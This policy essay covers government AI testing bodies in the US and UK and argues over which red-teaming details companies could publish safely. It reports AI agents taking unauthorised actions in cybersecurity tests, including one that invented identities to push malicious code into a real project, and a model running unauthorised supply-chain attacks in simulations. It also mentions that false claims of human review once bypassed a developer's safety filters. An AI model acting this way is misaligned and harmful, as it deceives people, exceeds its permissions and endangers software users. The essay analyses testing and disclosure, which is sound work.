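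The American centre then became less open. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the May agreements from its website without explanation, and that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials meant this as a pause while they carried out a new executive order on AI.

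In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of their hacking abilities. The government didn't disclose the text, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A company could say it had passed such a test, but the public wouldn't know what the test involved.

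By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. It receives $10 million a year. ABC News puts its British counterpart's budget at about eight times the centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times.

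The UK's AI Security Institute has continued to publish its results, including some that developers may not like. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But the institute depends on companies for early access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic didn't let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. If the institute gained access later, it could still test the model, but too late to get faults fixed before launch.

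The institute's own testing had also gone wrong. Weeks earlier, it had disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent invented identities to persuade a real software project to accept malicious code, but a person rejected it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI says the institute contained the activity involving OpenAI's models within about an hour of detecting it. Companies can reasonably ask government testers for better isolation, but Ticong found no public explanation of why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5.

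### What companies could safely publish

Government agencies publish car crash-test results without making real crashes more likely, but publishing a working jailbreak makes attacks easier. However, most of what outsiders need to judge a red-teaming exercise is much less dangerous than the jailbreak itself.

| Information | What outsiders could judge | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, safeguards and dates | Whether the result applies to the product they use | Very low |
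| Testers' skills, hours, attempts, access and cost | How hard anyone looked | Very low |
| Success rates before and after repair | Whether the repair worked | Low |
| Harms and languages left untested | Whether the result covers their own use | Moderate |
| General type of attack, after repair | Whether similar products may have the same fault | Moderate |
| Working attack text | Whether they can reproduce the result | High |

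Companies have little excuse for withholding the first three kinds of information. Partial figures are less helpful. For example, OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards, but hours alone don't show how many attacks succeeded or what the testers tried.

Deciding whether to disclose untested areas is harder. Feffer and colleagues want companies to identify important risks that they knowingly left out of testing. A company that admits it never tested its chatbot in Telugu warns Telugu speakers, but also shows attackers where to start. Attackers can try another language in minutes, though, while ordinary users may never learn that theirs wasn't tested. So companies should usually disclose such gaps, perhaps after a short delay to test the most dangerous ones.

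Describing the general type of attack can help other developers. Anthropic waited until it had patched its filters before revealing that false claims of human review had bypassed them. Other companies can now check their own filters for the same weakness. The shared reporting system that Longpre and colleagues proposed could spread such warnings, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest letting organisations subscribe to reports about particular models or kinds of harm.

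Two teams could also help outsiders estimate how many faults remain without describing any of them. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. If the first team finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10. If both teams found six of the same faults, the estimated total is 20, of which they have found 16. If they found only two of the same faults, the estimate rises to 60, with about 40 still undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher. Even so, readers learn much more from the overlap than from a statement that two expert teams tested the model, and publishing it gives an attacker almost nothing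 to use.

Someone still has to confirm that the published figures are accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to trust institutions about AI's high-stakes output when they could have verifiable evidence. The public can't fully verify the figures if the attacks stay secret, so an independent tester would have to see the attacks and say whether the company's summary is fair. The tester would need to be free to publish that verdict without the company's or the government's approval. It could also announce each exercise beforehand, with the model, the goal and the planned end date, so that the public would notice if no result appeared.
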